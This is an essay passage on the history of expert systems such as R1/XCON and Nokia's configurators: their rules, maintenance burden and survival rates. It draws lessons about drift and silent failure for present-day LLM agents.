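# What the rise and decline of deployed expert systems predicts about autonomous agents

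## What was an expert system, and what is an agent?

An expert system is a program that applies stored specialist knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules, to cases in one field, such as blood infections or orders for computers. Companies and hospitals put many of these programs into routine use in the 1980s, and the industry that sold them shrank soon afterwards. An agent is a large language model that works towards a goal in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. Companies now give agents work that ranges from programming to customer service. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, compares the two waves of enthusiasm and looks to the earlier one for hints of what may follow the present one.

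Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, took the word "expert" to imply narrow specialisation as well as competence, and thought that a system often succeeded because it was narrow. They did not count an ordinary payroll program as an expert system, even though it contains knowledge of tax, because that knowledge is mixed into the procedure. A programmer would have to recode the program before it could give tax advice, say on the effect of two more deductions. An expert system keeps its knowledge separate from the procedure, in a form that people can read and change.

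### Rules and the engine that applies them

A rule pairs some conditions with some actions. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, reproduce a tiny example from 1972, in which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a thermostat in four rules:

- If the temperature is above 70 degrees and below 72, stop.
- If the temperature is below 32, call for repairs and turn on the electric heater.
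- If the temperature is below 70 and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace.
- If the temperature is above 72 and the furnace is on, turn off the furnace.

The collection of rules is called the rule base, and its rules take effect only when a general program, the inference engine, applies them to a case. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes this arrangement in OPS, the language in which he wrote R1, a program that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. OPS has a memory for rules, a working memory for the facts of the current case, and an interpreter, which is the inference engine. On each cycle, the interpreter compares every rule with working memory, finds those whose conditions all hold, selects one and fires it, meaning that it carries out the rule's actions. Because these actions change working memory, different rules may match on the next cycle.

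Often several rules match at once, and the engine has to choose which to run first. Suppose the room is at 30 degrees and the furnace is off, so both the repair rule and the furnace rule match. R1 relied heavily on a strategy that prefers the more specific match. If one rule uses all the facts that another uses, plus others, it goes first. The repair rule checks only the temperature, while the furnace rule checks the temperature and the furnace, so the furnace rule goes first and turns the furnace on. On the next cycle the furnace rule no longer matches, so the repair rule runs and calls for repairs. The sequence follows from the rules taken together, without anyone having written it down, and adding one rule could change it.

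The engine contains no knowledge of furnaces, so it can be used in another field with a different rule base. The developers of Mycin, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections, kept its rules separate from its engine. According to National Academies Press' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, the engine without those rules became essentially the first expert-system shell, a ready-made engine to which users could add their own rules. Knowledge engineers supplied the rules for a shell. According to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, they interviewed experts, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When an answer was wrong, they traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the expert what to change.

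### One rule from R1

Digital let customers choose freely among hundreds of components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. R1 took an order for a VAX computer, added any parts the customer had left out, and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, counted 772 rules in the program, 480 of them about configuration and the rest more general. In a test on 50 orders averaging 90 components each, R1 fired an average of 1,056 rules per order and used two and a half minutes of processor time.

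Digital later called the program XCON. By September 1988 XCON held 10,129 rules, one of which is given in English in the University of Auckland course notes *Configuring the Computer System*. The rule uses 14 conditions and five actions just to put one disk drive into one cabinet.

The first conditions establish that the rule is relevant. The program must have reached the step of mounting equipment in containers, and the computer must not be any of five VAX models listed in the rule. The next conditions determine which drive to place. An RL02 drive must still need a place in a cabinet, and no drive of a kind that connects through a different channel may still be waiting. No other RL02 may be waiting if its controller (the circuitry that runs it) is closer to the processor, because those drives get space first if it runs short.

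Five conditions require that the drive needs a cable to its controller, that the controller needs a cable of a matching type, and that neither has the connection yet. The remaining conditions concern space. Any disk spaces in the ordinary cabinets must be full, and a special disk cabinet other than model "h9643" must be available with its top position free.

If all these conditions hold, the rule can fire. It marks the drive as configured and the top position as used, records the connection and the drive's location, and creates the labels for the diagrams. Other rules then choose the exact cable. The drive no longer counts as unconfigured, so the rule cannot fire for it again.

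Two features of this rule affect upkeep, the continuing work of keeping a deployed system correct. First, the rule names particular computers and a particular cabinet, so a new product can make it wrong even if nobody changes it. Second, its conditions leave out some of the reasons behind it. They mention only a free top space, while a comment beside the rule explains that the drive goes at the top because its disk is removable. Without the comment, a maintainer would have to guess why the position mattered.

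R1 was also unusual in that it ended a subtask and moved on when no rule for that subtask matched. McDermott had expected to need rules that checked whether each subtask had reached its goal, but found that he could do without them. This works well as long as the rule base is complete, but if a rule is missing, a subtask can end the same way before reaching its goal.

### The boom of the 1980s

Later expert systems followed the pattern of Dendral, which Stanford researchers began in 1965 to work out the structure of chemical compounds, and its successor Mycin. Prospector applied the method to mineral deposits. R1 became the standard evidence that the method paid, as Digital said that R1 and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Senator puts commercial investment at around $1 billion in 1985. US federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in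 1988, according to National Academies Press, helped by a military programme with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computing project did much to increase spending. Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday common sense for machines, drew more than $500 million from an industrial consortium, according to Communications of the ACM. The firms selling expert-system tools stayed fairly small. At a meeting of the field's pioneers, recorded in Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the historian Thomas Haigh observed that most of these firms seemed to have found real customers and reached revenues of $10 million to $30 million before "things happened to them". In the wider AI market, a US government study, *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, found that vendors' revenues more than doubled between 1988 and 1993,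 though dozens of vendors came and went and only one had sales above $40 million in 1993.

### What an agent is made of

A large language model is a program trained on a vast quantity of text to continue whatever text it receives. By itself it only produces text. To make an agent, developers connect the model to other software in a loop and add an agent set-up, which is everything around the model that a company writes and maintains: instructions, tool descriptions, reference documents, memory, permissions and tests.

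An agent might, for example, handle refunds for an online shop. Its set-up includes the returns policy, a page of instructions, and descriptions of three tools for looking up an order, paying a refund and passing the case to a member of staff. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. An ordinary program sends the model all of this as one long text. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The program does so, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. The model then outputs a request for a £40 refund. The program checks that the agent has permission to pay that much, makes the payment and adds a confirmation to the text. The loop ends when the model produces a reply to the customer instead of another tool request.

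Sumers and colleagues draw a formal analogy between a language model and a rule-based system. The oldest rule systems rewrote one string of symbols as another. A step by a language model is also a rewriting, X → XY, where X is the text so far and Y is a continuation. The difference is that many continuations are possible. The model assigns each one a probability, P(Yᵢ | X), and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The program may therefore treat two identical complaints about a kettle differently.

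A large part of language models' appeal is that nobody has to write the rewriting rules by hand. But a model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, which a person can't read as they could a rule. Sumers and colleagues regard this opacity as the main disadvantage of language models compared with the older systems.

Agents are now common in large companies, though estimates vary with the question asked. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40% of respondents at organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. About two in ten of all respondents were scaling agents that write software. In a survey by the outsourcing company Genpact, 79% reported agents "in production", but only 20% said their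 companies used them broadly and consistently (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*, 2026). Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, a vendor's account, describes agents spreading from programming into research, customer service, financial planning and supply chains.

The parts of the two kinds of system correspond roughly as follows.

| Function | Expert system | Agent |
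|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | Rule base | Written instructions and reference documents, plus what the model learned in training |
| Applying it to a case | Inference engine | Large language model |
| Facts of the current case | Working memory | The text that the model receives on each turn of the loop |
| Output | Changes to working memory, printed results | Replies and calls to software tools |
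| Upkeep | Knowledge engineer, with a human expert | Whoever maintains the agent set-up |

The match is loosest in the second row. An inference engine contains no knowledge of the subject it is applied to, such as disk drives, while a language model comes with a great deal of knowledge that the company using it did not write and cannot inspect. The model also often belongs to another firm.

### Drift, silent failure and brittleness

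At the pioneers' meeting, Paul Harmon, who had followed the industry as a market analyst, pointed out that human experts keep learning. He said a knowledge base that one company passed to another might be state of the art at first, but it would be out of date within a year or two. This is an example of drift, a change in the cases, the correct answers, the connected software or the model itself that makes a working system less fit for its task.

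A little notation keeps these changes apart. Let p(x) be the share of incoming cases that are of type x, g(x) the correct answer to such a case, and f(x) the answer that the system gives. The error rate is the sum of p(x) over all the types for which f(x) differs from g(x). It can rise in several ways, which the imaginary refund agent can illustrate:

- The mix of cases changes. Suppose the agent handles 98% of domestic requests correctly but only 70% of foreign ones, and the shop begins to advertise abroad. If the foreign share goes from 5% to 40%, overall accuracy falls from 96.6% to 86.8%. Only p has moved. The agent is exactly as good at each kind of request as before.
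- The correct answer changes. The shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14. A customer who asks on day 20 should have got a refund last month and should not get one now. Here g has moved, and an agent still working from the old policy document gives the old answer.
- The connected software changes. After an update, the order system writes dates with the month first, so that 4 March arrives as 03/04 and the agent treats it as 3 April. The case and its correct answer are what they always were, but the agent receives a garbled version of the case.
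- The model changes. The supplier replaces it with a newer version, and the same instructions now produce a more generous reading of "damaged in transit". This time f has moved, although nobody at the shop has edited anything.

The last of these had no close counterpart in the 1980s. Bobrow and colleagues mention that Digital rewrote the OPS engine in another programming language, but Digital chose to do so, for speed. The other changes were familiar at the time. Xerox had a prototype for diagnosing faults in a disk unit that was consuming 30% to 50% of its repair group's resources. Work on the prototype stopped for three months, and by the time it resumed, Xerox had replaced the disk with one whose electronics fitted on a single board that a technician could swap. The knowledge about the old disk was obsolete because the cases it covered no longer came up.

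A silent failure is wrong or missing output that raises no error and that nobody notices at the time. The garbled date can easily cause one if the agent concludes from it that a customer is outside the returns period, sends a refusal and closes the case, while every piece of software involved reports success. Drift is not always silent. If the order system had stopped responding altogether, somebody would probably have heard about it within the hour.

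Brittleness means failing badly just outside the range of cases a system was built for, with no sign that it has passed the limit. Some writers have used the word more loosely. The AI pioneer John McCarthy called expert systems brittle because a small advance in knowledge or change in practice could make them obsolete, which is closer to drift. In the narrower sense, a system can be brittle from its first day in use. Bobrow and colleagues thought that knowledge engineers should work out with the expert where the knowledge ceases to apply, but noted that rule bases often left those limits unstated. Mycin, for instance, linked symptoms to diseases without any model of how a disease produces its symptoms, so it had no other way to reason about a case that did not fit its rules.

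Even the four-rule thermostat has this defect. When the room is at 65 degrees and the furnace is running, no rule matches, which is correct because the thermostat only needs to wait. When the room is at 95 in a heat wave and the furnace is off, no rule matches either, but this time it is because Newell and Simon wrote no rules for cooling. The thermostat looks the same from the outside in both cases.

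## How many deployed expert systems lasted?

Given drift and brittleness, we would expect deployed expert systems to have stayed useful only briefly. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) examined what became of the first commercial ones, which companies built in the early and mid-1980s. Gill took an important group of systems from a 1987 catalogue, traced them by telephone and gathered details on each. Between 1987 and 1992, most of them fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

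Gill concluded that many of these systems were short-lived mainly because users did not accept them, the company could not keep their developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. Missed technical or economic targets did not explain the systems' short lives.

These causes partly depend on the technology. Losing a developer matters most when nobody else can follow the rule base, as with the XCON rule whose purpose is clear only from a comment beside it. The finding also relies largely on people's accounts of their own projects, and a manager who had sponsored a system might find it easier to blame a reorganisation than to admit that the system's answers were poor.

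The survival figure is probably too high. The catalogue listed systems that someone had thought worth announcing, and Gill could ask only about those that could still be traced. A system whose company had closed, or whose staff had all left, would have been harder to trace and less likely to still be running.

Other work from the period supports the emphasis on people. Gill (1996), in *Expert Systems Usage*, found that long-term use of systems from the same generation depended on how the systems had changed their users' tasks. Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995), in *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, analysed information from 69 IBM project managers and linked success to the quality of the developers and tools, user characteristics and how much users had taken part in development. However, they measured success by user satisfaction, which is weak evidence of whether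 a system was still running five years later.

### A comparison with ordinary software

Companies abandon ordinary software too, so a loss of two-thirds in five years may be less unusual than it sounds. Figures from the period are scarce. In 1991, the researchers Tamai and Torimitsu surveyed the computing departments of Japanese corporations that used mainframes and obtained the lifespans of 95 systems. Shape of Code's *Break even ratios for development investment decisions* (2012), a post on a blog about software engineering data, fits a curve to these lifespans.

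The curve assumes that the same share of systems, s, survives each year, so the share left after n years is sⁿ. For the Japanese systems, the best fit is s = 0.88, which leaves 53% after five years and gives a half-life (the time until half the systems are gone) of 5.4 years. Gill found that one-third of systems were left after five years, which corresponds to s = 0.80 and a half-life of just over three years.

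The estimate for ordinary software is sensitive to small changes in s. If s is 0.86, the half-life falls to 4.6 years, and if s is 0.90, it rises to 6.6. A different fit to the mainframe data on the same blog, Shape of Code, gives about seven years. The blog also has half-life estimates for 134 discontinued Google services and, in *Half-life of Microsoft products is 7 years* (2025), for discontinued Microsoft products.

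| Systems | Source | Half-life in years | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems, 1987–1992 | Gill | 3.2 | 33% |
| Japanese mainframe systems, first fit | Shape of Code | 5.4 | 53% |
| Japanese mainframe systems, second fit | Shape of Code | 7.1 | 61% |
| Google services | Shape of Code | 4.1 | 43% |
| Microsoft products | Shape of Code | 7 | 61% |

Based on the mainframe figures, companies would have lost about 40 to 50 of every 100 ordinary systems in the time they lost 67 of every 100 expert systems. Ordinary turnover could therefore account for more than half of the expert systems lost.

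The true gap may be wider. According to Shape of Code, all three datasets on ordinary software list only products that have ended, so the estimates can leave out many long-lived ones. But the gap may also be narrower, because "thriving" is a stricter test than survival. A program with one occasional user would probably have counted as alive in the Japanese survey.

A second source implies a similar rate. *Software should live longer* (Zvegintzov, 1998) cites a study in which applications of fundamental importance to their organisations had a mean age of 9.4 years, up from 4.75 years in 1980. These applications were still running, so the study measured their age rather than their lifetime. But if companies lose old and new systems at the same rate, and replace each one they lose, the mean age equals the mean lifetime. A mean of 9.4 years then implies that 59% of systems last another five years.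 The same calculation for 1980 gives 35%, almost exactly Gill's figure for expert systems. However, much of the software in use in 1980 was probably young because companies were computerising new work, which would make the calculation misleading for that year.

Some of the causes of disuse also affected other kinds of software. *Beyond the EPR*, a study of software in hospital departments, describes how departments could lose support for a system when the clinician who had written it left. Some of these systems stayed in use although nobody maintained them.

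### What published reports leave out

The business literature gave a much rosier picture. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* drew on publications from those years, 97% of which had appeared since 1986, and found records of 440 expert systems in use. The survey reports that many of the systems cut tasks from days to hours, minutes or even seconds, and it calls expert systems indispensable to effective management.

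A total of this kind counts announcements, and developers tend to write about a system when it is new and working but have little reason to publish again when the company switches it off. A system described in a 1988 paper and abandoned in 1990 would still be counted in 1993. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2003), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, observe that most published descriptions cover prototypes or systems that had been in use only briefly. If the 440 systems fared as Gill's did, their owners stopped using about 290 of them within five years.

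Surveys that started from organisations found much less activity. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* reports that UK organisations made very little use of expert systems, often only in routine roles. In a survey for the Alvey Directorate, which ran a British government computing research programme, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that the operational projects were relatively simple in form and scope.

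Many systems were also small. Nurminen and colleagues cite a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, most of which were very small and had a single developer. *System Life Expectancy and the Maintenance Effort* (Swanson and Dans, 2000) found that among ordinary software systems, larger ones had a longer remaining life expectancy. Part of the difference in lifespan between expert systems and mainframe software may therefore come from size.

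### Eight systems at Nokia

Nurminen and colleagues followed eight systems that Nokia Research Center developed between 1986 and 1990, for Nokia itself and for customers. They had worked on these systems themselves and chose the most influential and widely used, so the group can't be used to estimate how often systems survive. The study is useful as a record of what happened to particular systems over 10 to 15 years.

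By the time they wrote, three of the eight systems were no longer in use. DMG, which helped find faults in radio equipment at the factory, lasted about four years. CabCon, which designed cables, and DXCON, which configured telephone exchanges, each lasted about seven years. Three others were still in use in some form, and the remaining two probably were.

DXCON configured telephone exchanges, much as XCON configured computers. Some operations took half an hour even after several attempts to speed them up. Nokia still used it to configure several hundred deliveries, and stopped only when fixed telephone exchanges became less important to its business. This is a clear case of changed priorities, one of the causes on Gill's list.

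NICAD designed boiler plants for the paper industry. Each component had rules for calculating its dimensions from those of other components, so a change in one place spread through the whole design. A separate company took over the program in 1989 and was still developing it more than a decade later.

Only one part of RFT, a system for designing radio circuits, remained in use: its graphical interface for drawing circuits, which was attached to another company's circuit simulator. RFT also had a layer of rules that translated an engineer's problem for several specialised programs. This layer worked in pilot cases, but it was too inflexible and confused users by hiding too much from them. The system's design rules, collected from experienced engineers, were fairly easy to put into a prototype but hard to keep up to date.

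Something similar happened to Nokia Planner, which began as an attempt to automate project planning. It could schedule tasks automatically, but users mostly preferred to move them by hand, and the program became a visual planning tool. Nurminen and colleagues say that in almost all of the eight projects, the advanced AI parts shrank and conventional ones took over. Counting surviving programs therefore overstates how much of the original expertise survived.

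NICAD, RFT and Nokia Planner all moved to independent companies, and of the eight systems they had the most users and lasted longest. Nurminen and colleagues suggest that this is because the tool is a specialist company's main product. Inside a large manufacturer, a support tool's benefits are indirect and hard to measure, so it is vulnerable when the manufacturer decides to concentrate on its own main products.

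#### Why narrow systems were exposed

Common advice in the 1980s and 1990s was to keep an expert system narrow. Nurminen and colleagues agree that a narrow system is easier to build and can give very good answers, but they think it is more likely to become useless when its field changes. They picture the field as a stretch of a horizontal line and the quality of a system's answers as height, so a narrow system is a tall, thin block and a wide one is a low, broad block. If the field shifts slightly along the line, for example because a new technology arrives, the thin block can end up entirely outside it, while most of the broad block still overlaps.

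Suppose a repair department sees ten kinds of fault, all equally common and each taking the same amount of work. A narrow system does all the work on one kind, and a wide system does half the work on eight. The narrow system saves 10% of the department's labour and the wide one saves 40%. Then a redesigned part eliminates the fault that the narrow system handled but introduces a new one that neither system covers. The narrow system now saves nothing, while the wide one still saves at least 35%. But the wide system never finishes a case, so the department always needs a human expert.

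The argument is plausible, and the Xerox fault-finding prototype is a good example, because Xerox replaced the disk unit it was built to diagnose. But the Nokia cases do not test the argument well. Only two of the eight systems, DMG and MATIAS, were narrow. DMG had the shortest life of the eight. MATIAS, which assessed farm loans for a Finnish bank, had one of the longest, as it dated from 1986 and was probably still running. DXCON was a wide system, but that did not protect it when Nokia lost interest in the whole field.

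### Why did the industry shrink?

The cause of these losses matters more than the rate for predicting what will happen to agents. If expert systems failed because experts' knowledge was too hard to write down, agents may not fail the same way, because language models already contain a great deal of knowledge. A more capable model would help less if companies dropped working systems because nobody maintained them or wanted to use them.

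The Computer History Museum's transcript of a 2018 meeting shows that the pioneers disagreed about the cause of the decline. They argued mostly about the vendors, which could fare differently from the deployed systems. Customers can keep using a system after its vendor closes, or drop it while the vendor prospers.

#### Knowledge was too hard to obtain

Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the vendors IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, recalled asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in 1987 what he should tell people in the United States about expert systems. The head replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Reid Smith, formerly of the oil-services company Schlumberger, suspected that the tools on sale had not helped much with acquiring knowledge, which was most of the work. Doug Lenat, who led the Cyc project, thought the tools were too complicated. Customers of another vendor, Inference,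 turned off most of its product's advanced features because they did not understand them, and what was left could not do enough to pay for itself.

This explains why companies built fewer systems than the vendors had hoped. It explains less well why they abandoned systems already in use, because by then somebody had obtained the knowledge. The survival data suggest a related problem, which was keeping that knowledge current. RFT's design rules became a burden only after the prototype, and Gill's list includes both the loss of developers and the handover to maintenance. Feigenbaum had noted some years before the meeting that companies were unwilling to pay for updates to a knowledge base, although Digital spent millions of dollars a year updating XCON's.

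Peter Friedland, also of IntelliCorp, thought companies would maintain a system that preserved the skill of one irreplaceable person. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, quotes a case that fits, from a fermentation plant belonging to the drug company Eli Lilly. An expert system there began checking fermentation data in place of a specialist called Phil, which saved him 40 hours a month. If it detected a problem, or its result was uncertain, it paged Phil or an assistant. Phil retired in 1993, and Lilly staff were still describing the system as a success in 2000.

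#### The vendors were badly managed

Feigenbaum also blamed management. AI was on the fringe of business in the early 1980s, he said, so the new companies could not attract first-rate executives. IntelliCorp went through five chief executives. Friedland believed one of the companies would have survived if it had found a leader as good as Oracle's Larry Ellison.

Others at the meeting were unconvinced. Burton Grad, who chaired the session, accepted that individual software companies often disappear, but pointed out that the market for relational databases had still become enormous. The historian Thomas Haigh thought somebody would have made a fortune from databases even without Ellison. Brad Allen of Inference suspected that good managers go where there is money to be made, in which case expert systems lacked them partly because there was little money in the business. Paul Harmon, the market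 analyst, objected to Grad's suggestion that the founders had been too academic. The vendors of mainframe and PC tools were not academics, and their sales faded at about the same time.

Poor management at the vendors also does little to explain Gill's results, because the managerial failures Gill lists occurred at the companies that used the systems. A vendor could do little, for example, to stop a customer's developer from leaving. Vendors' weakness did affect users at Nokia, where developers moved their systems from specialised AI computers and tools to ordinary ones, partly because the specialist suppliers served too small a market to provide the reliability and support that a serious product needed.

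#### There was no market for general tools

Harmon's explanation was that there had never been much demand. He said that a few companies needed expert systems, many more needed something simpler, and no great demand had appeared in the following 30 years. When Grad raised this with the group, Friedland and Lenat rejected it outright. They had built companies on the opposite assumption, so their reaction is not strong evidence against Harmon.

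Allen's account of Inference suggests how the founders could have misjudged demand. Soon after its product went on sale, the company was taking in a million dollars a month, but the buyers were early adopters and much of the money came from the government. After experimenting with the product, these customers decided that it was too expensive or that they would do the work themselves. Forecasts made the later disappointment worse. Gaines reproduces a 1985 projection that the AI market would grow from $719 million that year to $4.2 billion in 1990. According to Gill, the market turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller than a predicted $4 billion. Vendors' revenues were still growing after 1988, so part of the "decline" was a shortfall from what investors had expected.

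The Nokia evidence supports Harmon on general tools. Nurminen and colleagues found that buying a general-purpose shell and filling it with rules did not work for engineering. Their teams often had to write a special engine for a field or special programs for editing its knowledge. They built only one of the eight deployed systems, MATIAS, with a shell.

Some individual applications, however, were clearly worth the money. Denny Brown of Teknowledge described a system that looked for fraud and mismanagement in the accounts of car dealerships for GMAC, the finance arm of General Motors. Shortly before the trial version was ready, a dealership's bankruptcy cost GMAC $8 million. When GMAC ran the program on the dealership's past accounts, it detected the problem in accounts from about a year before the bankruptcy. A lack of demand for general tools cannot explain why a company would abandon an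 application that was worth the money, and Gill found that many of the abandoned systems had not failed for economic reasons.

#### Ordinary software absorbed the technology

The remaining explanation is that expert systems largely stayed in use, but people stopped calling them expert systems. Gaines calls this the Michie effect, after the AI pioneer Donald Michie. People think a problem needs artificial intelligence until somebody solves it, and then they regard the solution as ordinary computing. Feigenbaum told the 2018 meeting that some Oracle employees came to his tutorial on expert systems in the mid-1980s. By the afternoon coffee break, they had decided that they could build the technique into their own product and did not need the specialist companies.

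Several vendors made this move themselves and began to sell "business rules" software, which stores a company's policies as if-then rules and applies them automatically. Neuron Data, which had sold an expert-system shell, became Blaze Software and supplied rule technology for business systems and websites. Harmon had heard that the bank Wells Fargo once had 300 people working on such rules.

The absorption of expert systems into conventional software explains well why the vendors disappeared, and it may mean that Gill's survey missed some survivors. A company that had rewritten its expert system in an ordinary programming language might well have told a caller that the system was gone. But a technique can outlast the systems that first used it. At Nokia, conventional software absorbed RFT's interface but not its design rules.

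Harmon also noted that builders of business-rules systems rarely interview experts about how they make difficult judgements. They mostly use procedures that a company or government has already written down in a manual. Somebody has to revise the manual when a policy changes, whether or not a computer uses it, so part of the upkeep happens anyway. MATIAS, the only deployed Nokia system to use if-then rules successfully, also took most of its knowledge from written loan policies and regulations. Even so, its few thousand rules were difficult to check and maintain.

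## Why did expert systems need constant rewriting?

Many expert systems besides MATIAS were hard to maintain. Digital's staff kept changing R1, later called XCON, for most of the 1980s. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit described this work from inside Digital and thought that upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

The rewriting was needed partly because Digital kept bringing out new computers and partly because writing the knowledge as rules added its own difficulties. Companies that run agents still have changing products, but they no longer write rules of this kind.

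### R1's first two years

The version of R1 that McDermott demonstrated in April 1979 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. By September it had about 750, so it needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. McDermott could obtain most of this extra knowledge only from R1's mistakes. Experts studied its diagrams, pointed out errors and said what should have happened. McDermott then found the rule responsible and either corrected its conditions or split it into two rules for situations it had treated as one.

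In the formal test, six experts found 12 mistakes in 50 orders. The developers corrected them, and Digital put R1 into regular use in January 1980, expecting it to get at least 90% of orders right before long. But between May and December, staff at the assembly plants reported problems with about 40% of orders. The reports had five causes, all about equally common: a wrong component description, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a data entry mistake, and confusion by the person complaining.

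On those figures, R1's own rules and data were at fault in roughly 24% of orders. R1 had also made 24 mistakes per hundred orders in the formal test, so correcting them seems to have made little difference. Orders had become more complex in the meantime, which may explain some of this. But we would also expect little improvement if most mistakes came from rare situations, each of which needed its own correction.

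In the first half of 1980, McDermott and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University rewrote R1 in a newer version of OPS. The work took four person-months and cut the rule base to about 500 rules. The 772 rules that McDermott counted in 1980 were in the older version. The team eliminated about 150 of the old rules by removing redundancy, replacing several rules with one general rule, or finding a simpler way to do the same thing. McDermott concluded that a program like R1 has to grow piece by piece, which leaves a convoluted rule base that maintainers find hard to follow. He expected R1 to need at least one more rewrite.

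By December 1980 R1 was back up to about 850 rules. About 100 of the new rules supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing, and the other 250 gave R1 new abilities. In July, for example, a plant manager complained that R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders. Adding them had been one of the main reasons for building R1, but when a plant received an incomplete order, it assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest. As a result, it could not build from R1's diagrams for about a fifth of orders. The developers added some 50 rules so that R1 would configure these orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without whatever depended on them. Additions like this required almost no change to the existing rules, which McDermott considered an advantage of rule-based programs.

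Digital formed a group of 12 people to look after R1: a manager, three people who collected data on components, five who maintained the rules, and three who worked on how other departments used the program. The five maintainers took about three months each to learn the rule language. But according to Polit, the group needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could take over. Most of its members were engineers with no background in AI. When Digital acquired XSEL, a related program for sales staff, R1's maintainers had no time to look after it, so the company had to train more people. It eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

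### From 850 rules to 6,200

Digital later extended the program to the rest of its product range. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history, draws on a 1984 retrospective by McDermott and his Digital colleague Judith Bachant. According to this history, XCON had about 3,300 rules in November 1983 and could configure every system that Digital sold in significant volume. The number of component descriptions it relied on had grown from 420 in 1979 to 5,500. KubeDojo's summary is that wrong or missing rules could become rare, but missing descriptions and new products still caused problems.

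By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, according to Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987). They considered XCON's performance satisfactory but said it was becoming harder to change.

| Date | Rules (mostly approximate) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
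| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| 1982 | 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | University of Auckland |

From the end of 1980, the rule base doubled a little more often than every two and a quarter years.

Digital had good reason to keep paying for this. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's lecture notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon*. (Digital's figure of more than $40 million included a second system.) Any such estimate depends on a guess at what the orders would have cost without the program. Still, if upkeep cost several million dollars a year, as Feigenbaum's recollection implies, the estimated savings were much larger. Few companies had an application valuable enough to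 support that much maintenance.

Changing half of the 6,200 rules each year meant changing 3,100, or about 12 every working day. If every rule was equally likely to change, only one in eight would have gone three years unchanged. Changes probably clustered around the newest products, so some old rules may have stayed the same for years while maintainers rewrote others several times.

### How one change affects other rules

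Twelve changes a day might be manageable if each affected only the rule that somebody had edited. An imaginary rule base for disk drives shows why this is often not so. It starts with two rules:

- If a drive needs a place and a cabinet has space, put the drive in the cabinet and note that it needs a cable.
- If a drive needs a cable, add one to the order.

Now the company launches a heavy drive that has to go at the bottom of a cabinet. A maintainer adds a rule: if a drive needs a place, a cabinet has space, the drive is heavy and the bottom position is free, put the drive there. This rule is more specific than the general placement rule, so the inference engine runs it first. Once the heavy drive has a place, the general rule no longer matches. But only the general rule records that a drive needs a cable, so the cable rule never fires for heavy drives, and they reach the customer without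 cables.

Nobody edited the two original rules, and all three rules look sensible when read separately. The program raises no error because, as in R1, the subtask ends when no more rules match. To avoid the mistake, the maintainer had to know that the general rule did two jobs and that another rule depended on the second job.

With n rules, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact in some such way. From 1980 to 1987, the number of rules grew about eightfold, from 772 to 6,200, while the number of pairs grew about 65-fold, from about 298,000 to about 19 million.

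Most pairs of rules would never have interacted. McDermott calculated that, on average, only three of R1's rules could fire immediately before any given rule, and only three immediately after it. At that rate, 6,200 rules would have fewer than 19,000 direct links. But effects can pass along a chain. If each rule can lead to three others, a change could in principle reach 3⁸ = 6,561 rules within eight steps, more than the whole rule base, and R1 took about a thousand steps to configure an order. Real chains overlap heavily, so the true reach would be smaller, but a maintainer could not tell how far a change would reach by reading the rule.

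Other programmers had the same trouble. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development*, a University of Maryland report, describes rules that match when they should not, rules that run in an unpredictable or wrong order, and programs whose behaviour is hard to change. It attributes these problems to the way rule languages control which rule runs next, and to programmers' limited awareness of that control. Yen, Juang and MacGregor argue in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that rules are hard for others to understand or modify because programmers usually don't specify what job each rule does. In the disk example, a note that the general rule also starts the cabling would probably have prevented the mistake.

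#### What RIME changed

Digital's remedy was to begin writing XCON's successor in RIME, a new rule language. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues explain in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that Digital's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. The R1 project therefore found ways to divide the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range.

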